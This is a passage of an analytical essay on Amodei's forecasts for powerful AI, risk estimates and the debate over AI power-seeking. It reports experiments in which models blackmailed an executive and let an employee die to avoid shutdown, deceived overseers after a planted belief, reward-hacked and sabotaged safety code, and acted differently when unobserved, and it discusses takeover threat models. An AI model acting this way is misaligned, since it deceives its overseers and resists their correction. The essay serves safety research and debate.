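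He doubted that the feedback loop would close the gap. He estimated that making engineers ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%, because progress also depends on research ideas and computing power. He expected the last few skills needed for full automation to be the hardest to teach, and thought more than a year could pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI. A breakthrough large enough to break the trend could still bring it sooner, but he thought such breakthroughs happen about once a decade.

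Greenblatt took seriously the objection that AI had gone from almost no ability to do software engineering alone to fair competence in about eighteen months, and so might reach full competence in another eighteen. He accepted that the trend covered only a short period and that METR's measure might be a poor guide. Even if events had matched the fast path through June 2026, with engineers working three times as fast, he would have raised his chance of powerful AI by early 2027 only to about 15%.

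He made up this path himself, though carefully, and Anthropic never adopted it. The 50% he assumed for early 2027 is higher than what Amodei told Patel three months later. The test is therefore a fair way to judge the sentence on Anthropic's web page, but it is too strict for Amodei's personal forecast.

### Where the forecast stands in December 2026

By Amodei's own account, powerful AI has not arrived. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, he wrote that AI was surpassing human abilities "in domain after domain" but "isn't yet capable" of full recursive self-improvement, with no human involved. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, quotes the passage, which adds that AI may be capable of this in the near future. Millions of tireless programmers and engineers, each better than a Nobel laureate, ought to be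 able to build an AI model without human help. If AI can't do this, it lacks at least one of the properties of powerful AI. Amodei can't see everything inside rival companies, but he told Patel that if a country of geniuses existed, everyone in Washington would know.

AI has come furthest in mathematics. Amodei's definition requires a system that can prove theorems nobody has proved, and in January he wrote only that models were beginning to make progress on such problems. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, 2026). Many came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step, and OpenAI warned that the others could contain errors. Even if many of the manuscripts are wrong, AI has probably met this part of the definition. But mathematics is the easiest subject to check, so success there does little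 to settle Amodei's doubt about novels and scientific discoveries.

Whether AI can work alone for days or weeks is harder to judge, because models now exceed what METR's test can measure. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, evaluated in March, at 16 hours or more. Greenblatt's trend did not reach 16 hours until the end of 2026. If he was right to guess that company tasks are twice as hard, the model could do about a day's work inside Anthropic in March 2026, as the fast path required. On this measure, AI was about nine months ahead of the trend behind his scepticism.

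METR considers its figures above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that long. The next milestone on the fast path, two weeks of engineering by June, would correspond to about 160 hours on METR's scale, far above that limit, so nobody can tell from these results whether AI stayed on the path after March. A model that succeeds half the time also falls short of the smart employee Amodei describes, whom a manager could leave alone for a week.

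Amodei last gave figures for AI's use of ordinary software in February, when he told Patel that scores on OSWorld, a test of operating a computer through its screen, had risen from about 15% to 65–70% in fifteen months. He still named unreliable computer use as one of the things that kept AI out of jobs like video editing. The ability to run laboratory equipment largely follows from the ability to use software, since a system that can handle any software can handle a software-controlled robot.

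The number of copies depends less on research than on how many chips companies can install, and Amodei expected large enough clusters by about 2027. Whether the copies can work together on one large project depends as much on their judgement as on their number. AI research is a good example, and Anthropic has tried to measure how much of it Claude has taken over.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervise this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate it, so the exact figure deserves little trust. A rise that large in six months is still remarkable. If the share kept growing by 25 percentage points every six months, it would reach about half in February 2027. On the fast path, Claude would by then be leading virtually all of the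 work without supervision. The share could grow faster, but only a few months remain.

Freedom Bunker reports that Anthropic has also moved the first stage of training for its next leading model from November to January, and will wait longer if its safety work isn't ready. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, estimates that this delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research at the company continues. But a model that begins training in January has very little time to finish by March. A rival could reach powerful AI first. Freedom Bunker counts four new frontier models from Google between mid-October and 18 November, and quotes Google's Logan Kilpatrick as seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement".

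Anthropic's statement that "we expect" powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027 will therefore probably prove wrong, although Greenblatt's deadline is still seven months away. Amodei's own forecasts have held up better. In February 2026 he guessed one to three years, so even the low end of his range is still two months away, and measured progress since then has been faster than his most careful critic expected. He evidently still thinks the most dangerous systems are close. In September, according to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026), he argued that slowing down would be worthwhile if it gave "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability.

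## How much an early date should raise the figure

News that powerful AI is coming early should raise someone's estimate of catastrophe only to the extent that they think early AI is more dangerous than late AI. Someone who thought AI equally dangerous in 2027 and 2045 would have no reason to change an estimate with no deadline, while someone who thought it almost certain to cause disaster in 2027 but harmless by 2045 should raise theirs a great deal. A short calculation shows whether the date can explain the gap between Amodei's 25% and the much higher figures of people who expect AI about as soon.

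### The calculation

With only two possible dates, early and late, the weighted average behind an overall estimate is:

overall risk = P(early) × risk if early + P(late) × risk if late

P(early) is the probability that powerful AI arrives before some cut-off, such as the end of 2030. P(late) is the probability that it arrives after that or never, so the two add up to 100%.

Amodei has published neither conditional risk, so this example uses made-up numbers. Suppose someone gives early arrival an 80% chance, thinks the risk would be 15% if AI came late, and puts the overall risk at 25%. Late arrival contributes 20% of 15%, or 3 percentage points, to the overall risk, so early arrival must contribute the other 22. Since early arrival has an 80% chance, the risk if AI comes early must be 22 ÷ 0.8, or 27.5%.

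Suppose he lowers his chance of early arrival from 80% to 20% but keeps both conditional risks. His overall risk estimate becomes 0.2 × 27.5% + 0.8 × 15%, or 17.5%, which is only 7.5 points lower than before. The fall is small because the 60-point drop in the chance of early arrival is multiplied by the difference between the two conditional risks, which is only 12.5 points.

A pessimist might accept the original dates, and the same 15% risk for late AI, but put the overall risk at 70%. Late AI contributes 3 of those percentage points, so early AI must contribute the other 67, which makes his risk if AI comes early 67 ÷ 0.8, or about 84%. These two people agree about the timetable, but the pessimist thinks early AI is three times as dangerous.

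This result doesn't depend much on the choice of 15% for late AI. If early AI is at least as dangerous as late AI, the risk if early can't be lower than the overall figure, because the overall figure is an average of the two. It is highest when late AI is perfectly safe. It then equals the overall figure divided by the chance of early arrival, up to a maximum of 100%. That gives these limits:

| Chance of early arrival | Risk if early, for someone who says 25% overall | Risk if early, for someone who says 70% overall |
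|---|---|---|
| 20% | 25–100% | 70–100% |
| 50% | 25–50% | 70–100% |
| 80% | 25–31% | 70–88% |
| 90% | 25–28% | 70–78% |

If two people with these overall figures both give early arrival more than about a 36% chance (25 divided by 70), they must disagree about how dangerous early AI would be, unless they are counting different outcomes.

Amodei's place in the table depends on the cut-off for "early". In February 2026 he gave a 90% chance of a country of geniuses within ten years. With a ten-year cut-off, his 25% from the previous September implies a risk of 25–28% if AI comes early. He also had a hunch that the chance was 50% for the next one to three years. That cut-off gives a range of 25–50%, so he could consistently believe that powerful AI in 2028 would carry a 50% risk of catastrophe. But he would then have to believe that AI arriving later would be almost harmless, and nothing he has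 written suggests that.

The formula also treats the date as the only difference between early and late futures, but the reason for a delay would affect the risk too. If AI came late because governments had agreed to slow down, the agreement would probably make it safer. If it came late because today's methods had failed and developers had turned to a less familiar one, the extra years might help very little. In a September 2026 warning quoted by Axios, Paul Christiano gives no date but expects people to "permanently lose control" of superintelligence if they build it "without more robust alignment". On that view, the date matters only because it limits how much alignment can improve before superintelligence is built.

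### Why the figure hardly moved

Amodei's spoken estimates stayed between 10% and 25% from July 2023 to September 2025. Over that time, the years he names for powerful AI, 2026 and 2027, came much closer. If less time means more danger, it might seem that his estimate should have risen.

The estimate needn't have risen if Amodei already expected the early date in 2023. Suppose a student thinks in January that he has a 25% chance of failing an exam in June. If his revision goes about as well as he expected, he should still think so in May, because he always knew when the exam would be. He should raise the figure if the school moves the exam to an earlier date or if he falls behind.

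There is some evidence that Amodei had the early date in mind from the start. He says he has held his view of scaling since 2017, and in July 2023 he told Fortune's audience that models could help people do serious harm with biology within a couple of years. The dates he has published since October 2024 have moved about a year later, which is no reason to raise the figure. In 2007 he expected to wait until as late as 2040, so his date must have moved earlier at some point. If most of that shift came before his 2022 memo, the early date was already part of his estimate when he began giving it in public.

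Alternatively, his date may have moved earlier after 2023, while safety research made up for the lost time. Suppose his chance of early arrival had risen from 20% to 80% over the two years, while his overall figure stayed at 25% and his risk from late AI at 15%. His risk from early AI would have had to fall from 65% to 27.5%. That would be a large improvement for two years of research, and it would have had to offset the change in dates almost exactly.

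Some people at Anthropic do think the problem has proved easier than they feared. Benjamin Mann, another of the company's founders, said in a July 2025 podcast interview (*Anthropic's Benjamin Mann*, 2025) that his estimate of the difficulty had fallen "significantly" since he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in about 2016, because language models turned out to understand human values. But much of that fall may have come before 2023.

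Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, gave something closer to a measurement. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, which he adapted in November 2025 from a document for his colleagues, he recalled the odds he had given at the start of 2024 for three ways that training might produce a catastrophically misaligned model:

- Training a large enough model to predict text might be enough to give it harmful goals. He had put this at 5–10%.
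- Reinforcement learning might accidentally favour a misaligned "persona", one of the many characters that a model can imitate. He had put this at 10–15%.
- Extensive reinforcement learning on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company, might produce an agent that seeks money and power because these help with almost any task. He had put this at 20–25%.

By late 2025 he had cut the first figure to 1–5%, because models trained only to predict text had not developed goals of their own even as they grew much larger. But he had never thought most of the danger lay there. He gave no lower figure for misaligned personas, although researchers had found ways to reduce the problem. He still considered the third danger the most worrying, and thought developers had barely encountered it because they had done so little training of that kind. By his account, the smallest of the three risks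 had fallen by four or five points in two years, while the largest was roughly unchanged. Progress that small could not have offset a large change in dates.

According to Vesti.bg's *Шансът ИИ да убие хора е над 10%*, a Bulgarian article relaying BBC reporting, Anthropic still considered the risk of catastrophic harm from AI that automates research to be low in its August 2026 safety report. But it was less confident of this than before and saw early signs that progress might be accelerating. The report came out eleven months after Amodei last gave a number, so its findings can't explain why his figure had been stable up to that point. They do make it harder to assume that safety work has kept up since.

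Amodei may also never have calculated the figure. NDTV Profit quotes him explaining in September 2026 that his old probabilities were an easy way to say "there's some chance that things go wrong, but it's not all that high". A number chosen for that purpose need not change with the forecast date for powerful AI, because 10%, 17% and 25% all express that view about equally well.

Amodei's 2023 range of 10–25% was in any case too wide to reveal a change. In the example, someone who expects AI late arrives at 17.5%, the midpoint of that range, and someone who expects it early arrives at 25%, the top. Amodei could have switched from one view to the other between 2023 and 2025 without leaving his range. Jan Leike, who has co-led alignment research at both OpenAI and Anthropic, accepted an even wider range of 10% to 90% in 2023, according to *If Anyone Builds It*.

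Other estimates have been less steady. The same page quotes Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, as saying in 2023 that his p(doom) was over 80%, up from about 20% two years earlier. A change in expected dates could hardly explain that rise by itself, so he had almost certainly also changed his mind about how dangerous the technology was. Even if the probability he gave to early arrival had risen from 20% to 80%, his estimate would have risen by 60 points only if he thought early AI was certain to be catastrophic and late AI certain to be safe.

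For Amodei, the least likely explanation is that safety progress offset a large change in dates. The available evidence doesn't show which of the other two is right, and both may be, since he could have expected AI early all along and also expressed his worry as a round number. To settle this, he would have had to state his conditional risk twice, a few years apart, as Hubinger has begun to do for his three dangers.

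### People who expect AI about as soon

People who expect powerful AI at about the same time give different estimates of the risk of catastrophe, even inside Anthropic. This suggests that the date isn't the main reason for high estimates.

In his July 2025 interview, Mann put the chance of an existential catastrophe "or extremely bad outcome" at between 0 and 10%, with no deadline. Two months later, Amodei gave 25% for a similarly broad outcome. Their dates are also similar, since Mann gave even odds of "some kind of superintelligence" by about 2028. But Mann's test is easier to meet than Amodei's definition of powerful AI. An AI passes if an employer decides to hire it after a trial of one to three months and only then learns that it is a machine. Mann would expect the economy to be transformed once AI can pass in jobs that account for about half of all pay.

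If Mann gives early arrival a 50% chance and puts the overall risk at 10% at most, the risk he assigns to AI that arrives by 2028 can't be above 20%, even if he thinks later AI is perfectly safe. But he said the error bars on his range were very wide, that even trained forecasters struggle with probabilities below 10%, and that there are very few past cases to compare with. He mainly meant that things are "overwhelmingly likely to go well" and that far too few people work on the danger.

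Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, gives a much higher estimate. According to *If Anyone Builds It*, he put "AI doom" at 70% in 2023 and said that people who think it less likely than about 20% "are being very unreasonable". Amodei's 25% is just above that threshold, and Mann's estimate is below it. Kokotajlo's statement did not define doom or set a period. *Don't misread what the 70% means* (Hamamoto, 2026), a post on a company blog, reports that Kokotajlo gave 70% again on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, this time for things going "horribly wrong", which is not the same as human extinction. His estimate has apparently been as stable as Amodei's, so chief executives protecting their companies are not the only people whose estimates stay the same.

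His timetable is also close to Amodei's. The career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours describes his group's *AI 2027* as a forecast in which AGI arrives by 2027 and AI takes over by 2030. The scenario is one possible story, so he may not consider these dates the most likely. But if he thinks early AI is no safer than late AI, his overall figure of 70% means that he puts the risk from early AI at 70% or more, whatever chance he gives to an early arrival. Mann's risk for early AI is at most 20%. Their definitions can't easily explain the difference, because both men included outcomes short of extinction and neither set a deadline.

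MIRI is less definite about the date than Amodei but far more certain of disaster. *The Problem* gives the view of MIRI's scientists that smarter-than-human AI, if developed this decade, will result in "an unprecedented catastrophe". MIRI would be uncomfortable ruling out such AI within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. Many people who believed those dates but shared Mann's view of the technology would not be worried.

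Hubinger's public estimate, more than 10%, is harder to compare with the others because it covers only human extinction and only the next decade. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* reports that he wrote in the same post that Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to have one. Financial Express' *‘AI could kill all humans’* notes that the estimate was his personal view, not Anthropic's official figure, and that he considers the risk from current models low. RMF24's *Sztuczna inteligencja unicestwi ludzkość?*, a Polish report, notes that he worries instead about superintelligence emerging through recursive self-improvement faster than people had expected.

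With a ten-year deadline, the second half of the formula disappears, because superintelligence that arrives later can't kill anyone within the ten years. The ten-year risk is then the chance that superintelligence arrives in time multiplied by the chance that, if it does, it kills everyone before the deadline. If Hubinger thought arrival 80% likely, his figure of "more than 10%" would imply a conditional risk above 12.5%, and if he thought it 50% likely, above 20%. These are minimums, because "more than 10%" could mean 11% or 60%.

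News about when powerful AI will arrive should also change an estimate with a deadline much more than one without. If the risk of catastrophe given arrival is 20%, raising the chance of arrival within the decade from 20% to 80% quadruples the ten-year risk, from 4% to 16%. In the earlier example, which had no deadline, the same change in dates raised the overall risk only from 17.5% to 25%.

Hubinger's odds for the three training dangers are more comparable to Amodei's estimate, because they had no deadline and concerned catastrophe in general. Hubinger did not combine them himself, but if the three dangers were independent, the midpoints of his 2024 ranges would give about a 37% chance that at least one proved catastrophic. If they overlapped completely, the chance would be no higher than that of the likeliest danger, 20–25%. Both figures leave out misuse of AI by people, so he is probably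 at least as worried as Amodei.

Jacob Coxon, whose resignation prompted Hubinger's post, gave a short timeline but no percentage. He wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". According to International Business Times Australia's *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he said in later interviews that things could be out of control by the end of 2027 and that colleagues at Anthropic called the next year or two "crunch time". He saw no risk of extinction from current models. These statements show how soon he expects the danger, but "could" fits almost any probability, and a person might reasonably resign over a 5% risk of killing everyone.

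Coxon gives a reason why an early date might raise the conditional risk. In Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he says that companies under pressure to race "have to cut corners" or skip steps in overseeing their models. This was a prediction, because he had spent only four months at Anthropic and had not seen it compromise safety to beat a competitor. He had little to gain from exaggerating, since he left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested.

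According to NDTV Profit, Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon's concerns more than he disagreed, and that Coxon was criticising the speed of the whole industry rather than Anthropic. That was generous to Anthropic, because Coxon's resignation post, quoted by CBS News, had said of Anthropic and OpenAI that "neither company is acting responsibly". Still, the two men seem to agree that AI is coming soon and that racing makes it more dangerous.

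In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger explains in more detail how a shortage of time could be dangerous. He supports using AI itself as an alignment researcher once it is capable enough, but the AI might need a long time to solve the hardest problems, and companies in a race might not have that long. Developers would also need to align the AI researcher first, which could require solving some of those same problems. If he is right, a year's delay could help a great deal once such AI exists, but much less if the delay comes earlier and nobody uses it for alignment research.

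How much an early date matters depends on how hard the remaining alignment problems are, and Hubinger and his critics disagree about that even when they look at the same models. Hubinger thinks today's models are pretty well aligned, but that researchers have so far met only the easy versions of the problems, in which people can still check the model's behaviour. One reader replied under *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the evidence is already much better than he suggests. The reader argued that training starts from a mostly benign model, and that making it dangerous would take very strong training pressure, probably more than developers will ever apply.

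## Why Amodei thinks dangerous AI goals are not the default

Much of the disagreement about how dangerous early AI would be concerns the goals it would have. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, Amodei concedes that a country of geniuses could well take over the world if it tried. A moderate estimate of autonomy risk therefore needs some reason to think the AI probably wouldn't try.

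### Two positions he rejects

Amodei thinks the last few years have refuted the view that AI will never do anything dangerous unprompted because developers train it to do what people ask. People who hold this view, who he believes include Yann LeCun, argue that nobody worries about a robot vacuum cleaner murdering people, since there is nowhere for such an impulse to come from. But developers have seen models become obsessed with things, flatter users, avoid work, deceive people, and cheat on tasks by hacking the software around them. Amodei says training a model is more like growing something than building it.

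The opposite position is that AI will inevitably seek power. Amodei sets out the usual argument for it roughly as follows:

1. Developers train a model to achieve many different goals, such as writing an app, proving a theorem or designing a drug.
2. Certain strategies help with nearly all of these goals, and one of the most useful is to gain as much power as possible.
3. The model generalizes this lesson. It may come to want power for its own sake, or it may reason about each new task in a way that predictably leads it to seek power as a means.
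4. The real world is just another task to the model, so it seeks power there too, at people's expense. Once it is capable enough it takes control, and it disempowers or destroys humanity, probably as a side effect.

Specialists call the idea in the second step instrumental convergence. The argument requires only that an AI have a goal and recognize that people could interfere with it, so the AI doesn't need to hate people. The most worrying of Evan Hubinger's three training dangers, an agent that learns to seek money and power while running a company, is a version of the same argument.

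### Hidden assumptions and personas

Amodei objects that pessimists treat a vague argument about incentives as proof, though he doesn't say that any of these steps is impossible. The third step predicts how a model will generalize from millions of training situations, and he says such predictions have repeatedly failed. He thinks people who don't build AI systems every day badly underestimate how often a clean-sounding story turns out to be wrong.

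This is a good reply to someone who claims to be certain. It is much weaker against someone who thinks takeover is 60% likely, because an uncertain prediction can still be more likely true than false. The argument also counts against reassuring predictions, because if nobody can predict from first principles how a model will generalize, they can't predict that it will generalize well either.

Amodei objects more specifically that the argument assumes a model is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it by whatever means work best. He says Anthropic's researchers have found models to be far more psychologically complex, which he explains in terms of personas.

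To predict what a character in a novel will say next, it helps to understand what that character wants and believes. A model that learns to predict human writing therefore picks up a vast range of humanlike motives and personalities. Researchers believe that later training mostly selects one or more of these personas rather than giving the model a new goal. Developers can also teach the model how to carry out a task, so that it doesn't have to work out the method from the goal alone. A model with the persona of a good programmer would respond to a request for software by writing it, without first considering whether controlling the world's computers would make success more certain.

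If this is right, a model's starting point is roughly human, and most humans don't try to seize power when they are given a task. But the human writing it is trained on also describes tyrants, swindlers and murderers, so a humanlike persona might not be good. Amodei presents part of the theory as a hypothesis that his researchers are still testing. He also says in a footnote that the power-seeking story has other hidden assumptions, and that seeing them should make people less worried about that story but more worried about behaviour nobody has anticipated.

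Amodei concludes that misalignment is not "inevitable, or even probable, from first principles". The phrase "from first principles" limits his claim to what abstract argument alone can show, and leaves open what evidence from real models might show. Later in the essay he goes a little further and rejects the claim that something will go wrong "by default".

### The version of the worry he accepts

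Amodei accepts a more moderate version of the pessimists' case. Models develop strange and unwanted behaviours for many reasons. Some of these behaviours will be coherent and persistent, and that share may grow because longer tasks require more coherence. Some of the coherent behaviours will be destructive, at first to individuals and perhaps eventually to humanity. He thinks this is enough to make the danger real, even without a single account of how it would happen.

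He gives several examples of what might go wrong:

- A model has read many stories in which AI rebels against humanity, and they shape its expectations of its own behaviour.
- It takes a moral idea to an extreme, and decides that exterminating humanity is justifiable because people eat animals or have driven species to extinction.
- It concludes that it is in a video game, which it wins by defeating all the other players.
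- It develops a personality that people would describe as paranoid, violent or unstable if a human had it.
- It simply enjoys power, as some people like the idea of being an evil mastermind more than anything a mastermind might achieve.

Some readers thought these examples trivialized the danger. One complained that Amodei had dropped the main argument for power-seeking, that power helps with most goals, and replaced it with the possibility that an AI might read about the Terminator and copy it. The complaint is unfair, because Amodei offers the science-fiction case as one of several and says that the worry doesn't depend on any of them. But none of his examples covers an AI that seeks power because it has correctly worked out that power is useful.

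Amodei compares the risk to how people turn out after being raised. Parents and schools teach nearly everyone not to harm others, and most people learn it. A few cause severe harm anyway, because of how their brains work, a trauma, an obsession or bad surroundings. He thinks AI training could produce a much more powerful version of such a person, though this is "far from a certainty".

The comparison is less comforting than it sounds, because millions of people can stop one violent man, while a flaw in a model's training may affect every one of its millions of copies. Even if the flaw appeared in only one copy in 10,000, a country of 50 million geniuses would contain 5,000 dangerous ones.

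Amodei isn't persuaded that good AIs could keep bad ones in check, as people do with each other. AI companies use similar training methods, so their models might fail in the same way at the same time. A few bad copies might also use weapons that are much easier to attack with than to defend against. Zvi adds that the balance of power among people depends on human limits. A person can be in only one place at a time, has to work with unreliable allies, and eventually dies, whereas copies of one model might cooperate almost perfectly.

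Amodei also does not rely on companies catching a dangerous model before they release it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recognized some of Anthropic's alignment tests as tests. A test model behaved worse when researchers altered its internal workings to make it believe that nobody was evaluating it. He expects hidden flaws to be especially likely when AI becomes more powerful than people, because it will then have many more ways to deceive them.

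### Three experiments on Claude

Amodei supports the moderate version with three laboratory experiments. All three are evidence that AI can misbehave unprompted, but they differ in whether they fit his persona theory or the pessimists' power-seeking argument.

The best known of these tests is the blackmail test, which Anthropic published in June 2025. A model handling email for a fictional company read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. In one version, Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, and leading models from Google, OpenAI, xAI and DeepSeek did so in 79–96%. In another scenario, models would let a fictional employee die to avoid a shutdown.

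This result gives the power-seeking argument some support. A switched-off model can't achieve anything, so avoiding shutdown helps with almost any goal. But the model may also have been playing the scheming computer of science fiction, which would fit the persona theory. The test is weak evidence about ordinary use, because the designers left the model few other ways to achieve its goal. Claude was also much more likely to blackmail the executive in runs where it wrote that the situation was real (55%) than in runs where it wrote that it was being tested (about 7%).

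Amodei replies to critics who say such tests entrap the model. He argues that ordinary training may contain similar traps, which developers would recognize only afterwards. For example, developers may train a model to avoid bad behaviour and to obey humans, and the model may then observe that many humans behave in the ways it was trained to avoid.

One of the critics he had linked to pointed out that this reply doesn't fit the blackmail test. Anthropic had designed the test to show how a finished model might behave inside a company, so it matters whether a real company would present that situation. The critic added that the blackmail scenario was among the tests that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had recognized as fake. Amodei treats that recognition as a serious problem, so he can't easily dismiss complaints that the scenario looks fake. The critic seems right about this test, but the objection is much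 weaker against the experiment on cheating.

In another experiment, researchers gave Claude training data suggesting that Anthropic was evil. Claude then deceived Anthropic's employees and undermined their instructions because it believed it should work against evil people. Amodei doesn't say how often this happened. The result fits his persona theory better than the power-seeking argument, because Claude behaved like someone resisting a wicked employer. It is still alarming that one false belief was enough to turn Claude against the people in charge of it, even though its values may have been decent. A model could pick up a similar belief without any researcher planting it, since the internet is full of harsh criticism of AI companies.

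The third experiment concerned cheating, which researchers call reward hacking. Anthropic trained a model on programming tasks that it could pass without doing the work, for instance by making the test program report success. The model learned to cheat and then began to misbehave in ways that nobody had trained it to. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that the model tried to sabotage code for AI safety research in 12% of trials. By Amodei's account, Claude had been told not to cheat, cheated anyway, and decided that it must be a "bad person".

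To address this, the researchers told the model that it was welcome to cheat, because this would help them understand their training environments. It went on cheating but mostly stopped misbehaving in other ways. Amodei writes that this solved the problem, but Anthropic measured a 75–90% reduction in the other misbehavior.

This is the best evidence for the persona theory. The model cheated just as much under both instructions, so the rewards had taught it the same behavior. The instructions differed in whether cheating made it a bad character. The power-seeking argument doesn't obviously explain why a change of wording should matter so much. The experiment was also more realistic than the blackmail test, because it used environments from Anthropic's real training. It wasn't entirely natural, though, since the researchers had first taught the model about ways to cheat.

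A pessimist can draw a different lesson from the same result. The innocent-looking instruction "don't cheat" made a model much worse, and the researchers could correct it only because they found the problem while the model was still weak. Amodei largely agrees. He thinks developers can remove any one trap once they know about it, but that training probably contains a vast number of them.

### "Doomerism" and the case for high odds

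Ryan Greenblatt, who had tested Anthropic's forecast the previous November, replied to the essay by putting the chance of a misaligned AI takeover at about 40%. By takeover he means AI systems acquiring power in ways people would reasonably consider mostly illegitimate. Many people might survive some of these takeovers, but he considers a violent takeover that kills most people a central case.

Greenblatt agreed with the essay's main message but objected to its treatment of people like him. Amodei defines "doomerism" partly as thinking about AI risk in a quasi-religious way, then attributes the belief in inevitable power-seeking to many of the people who think this way. Greenblatt accepted that some people make sensational claims about doom, but said this has no bearing on whether the risk is very high, just as the existence of foolish optimists doesn't show that the risk is high. He also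 said that some of Anthropic's alignment researchers think the risk is much higher than Amodei suggests, and wished that Amodei had answered them.

Zvi was angrier and called the label an ad hominem attack. Amodei had blamed a political backlash against AI safety partly on pessimists whose language sounded like religion or science fiction. Zvi thinks the backlash came mainly from a coordinated effort by powerful economic interests. Even if Amodei is right about the backlash, that doesn't support his argument about AI's goals, because the pessimists could have put people off and still be correct.

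Greenblatt mainly argues that recursive self-improvement may quickly take AI beyond what Amodei defines as powerful AI, to systems far more capable than any human. People would often not understand what such a system was doing, even after a long investigation. He expects that training one with today's level of control would probably end in a takeover. Such a system might be years of ordinary progress ahead of today's models even if it arrived only months later, so studies of Claude's personas might reveal very little about it.

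Zvi similarly objects that a country of geniuses would obviously set about building better AI, so it makes little sense to ask what it would do over several years as if its abilities stood still. Amodei has argued that factors other than intelligence would soon limit this kind of progress, which partly answers the objection. If he is right, developers will work for some time with systems similar to the ones they have studied. Greenblatt's view implies instead that the persona theory describes a stage that AI will pass through quickly.

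Both critics are more pessimistic than Amodei about what will happen when powerful AI arrives, even though they are more doubtful that it will arrive soon. In reply to the January essay, Greenblatt gave it about a 25% chance of arriving within three years and a 50% chance within eight. Zvi gave it less than 10% by the end of 2027.

### Is goal-directedness an assumption or a conclusion?

Zvi calls the single-goal assumption a clear strawman and quotes a reply by Eliezer Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky says pessimists have often used the example of an AI that wants only to make paperclips because a single goal makes the mechanics easier to explain. He argues that an AI that wanted paperclips and staples, or a hundred different things, would be just as dangerous, because it could get more of all of them by taking control. Zvi adds that power is especially useful to an AI that isn't yet sure what it wants.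 He thinks that even an AI guided by virtues or moral rules would usually conclude that it should become more powerful.

A commenter who defended Amodei against the charge of strawmanning pointed out that an AI with many goals could still end up behaving as if it had one. Suppose it values a hundred things, and the more it has of each, the less it values getting more. Eventually it has nearly all it could want of most of them, and it devotes almost all its remaining resources to the one whose value levels off most slowly. The commenter thought Amodei had described the pessimists' prediction fairly, but was wrong to call it a hidden assumption when they had argued for it carefully.

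These arguments show that having several goals doesn't make an AI safe, but they don't fully answer Amodei, who also doubts that AI will choose its actions by working out what best achieves its goals. A person can value a hundred things and never try to maximize any of them. Zvi answers that current models are psychologically complex because complexity is the best way to cope with their limitations. He expects the complexity to disappear as the limitations do, and the AI to act optimally. He says the same thing happens to people when they become very good at something.

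In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Byrnes (2026), who works on the safety of AI modelled on the human brain, makes the most detailed argument that advanced AI will be goal-directed. He doesn't mention Amodei's essay, but he addresses the same evidence.

Amodei starts from the fact that an AI able to found a company and run it for years, or to invent a new field of science, could not be choosing its actions at random. He thinks there are only two realistic explanations for how it finds the rare actions that work. One is imitation, in which an AI predicts what a skilled person would do and does that. The other is consequentialism, in which it has desires about the future and searches for actions that will fulfil them.

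Byrnes accepts that today's language models aren't ruthless. He thinks this is because they get nearly all their abilities from imitating people, who mostly aren't ruthless either. But an AI that searches for whatever works will tend to turn harmless goals into dangerous ones. For example, "it's good if the human is happy" becomes a drive to make happiness as certain as possible, perhaps by drugging the human, and "it's bad to lie" becomes "it's bad to get caught lying".

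He then argues that imitation can't produce superintelligence, because it can't take an AI far beyond what people already know. In a discussion under the post, he imagined sealing millions of language models in a simulated world for the equivalent of thousands of years. Humans left to themselves invented language, science and industry, but he thinks today's models would get nowhere. He argues that to keep making progress, they would have to choose which new ideas to keep based on consequences. Over the centuries, what they had learned from imitating people would matter less and less. He concludes that developers will either modify language models to search for what works or replace them with another kind of AI that does. He expects the second, but thinks both lead to ruthless AI unless somebody invents a way to prevent it.

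One reader objected that language models might keep human social feelings while learning to imitate the way people invent things. Humans are an encouraging example because they pursue long plans and have put people on the Moon without most of them being ruthless. Byrnes agrees that humans are an exception, and credits social instincts that evolution gave them. He claims that nobody yet knows how to give an AI something similar, not that it can't be done.

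Another of Amodei's defenders argued that a capable AI might stay harmless because training may shape it to do the kinds of things that produce good software, without giving it the aim of making good software as likely as possible. Such an AI could follow an argument for taking over the world, find no flaw in it, and still not act on it. Experts often work like this. A chess master sees a good move without calculating every alternative, and most people get through life on habit and custom. The opposing reply was that somebody could then build a more powerful AI that does pursue its aims by any available means, and that competition would favour it. That reply depends on what companies choose to build, so it is a different argument from the claim that training by itself produces power-seeking.

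One participant in the debate who believes that competition favours power-seeking conceded that nobody has rigorously proved this, and thought it reasonable for Amodei to want a proof. So Amodei is right that the case for goal-directedness is unproven, though he is wrong to call goal-directedness a hidden assumption.

Byrnes's distinction also makes Amodei's optimism about personas harder to reconcile with his forecast. The persona theory mostly describes what models learn from imitating human text. Amodei expects rapid progress partly from more reinforcement learning, which rewards success rather than resemblance to people. If that training brings powerful AI by 2027, it may also weaken the humanlike personas. Byrnes thinks reinforcement learning has so far contributed little to what language models can do, but one of his readers pointed out that its share of training is growing.

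### From "not inevitable" to a number

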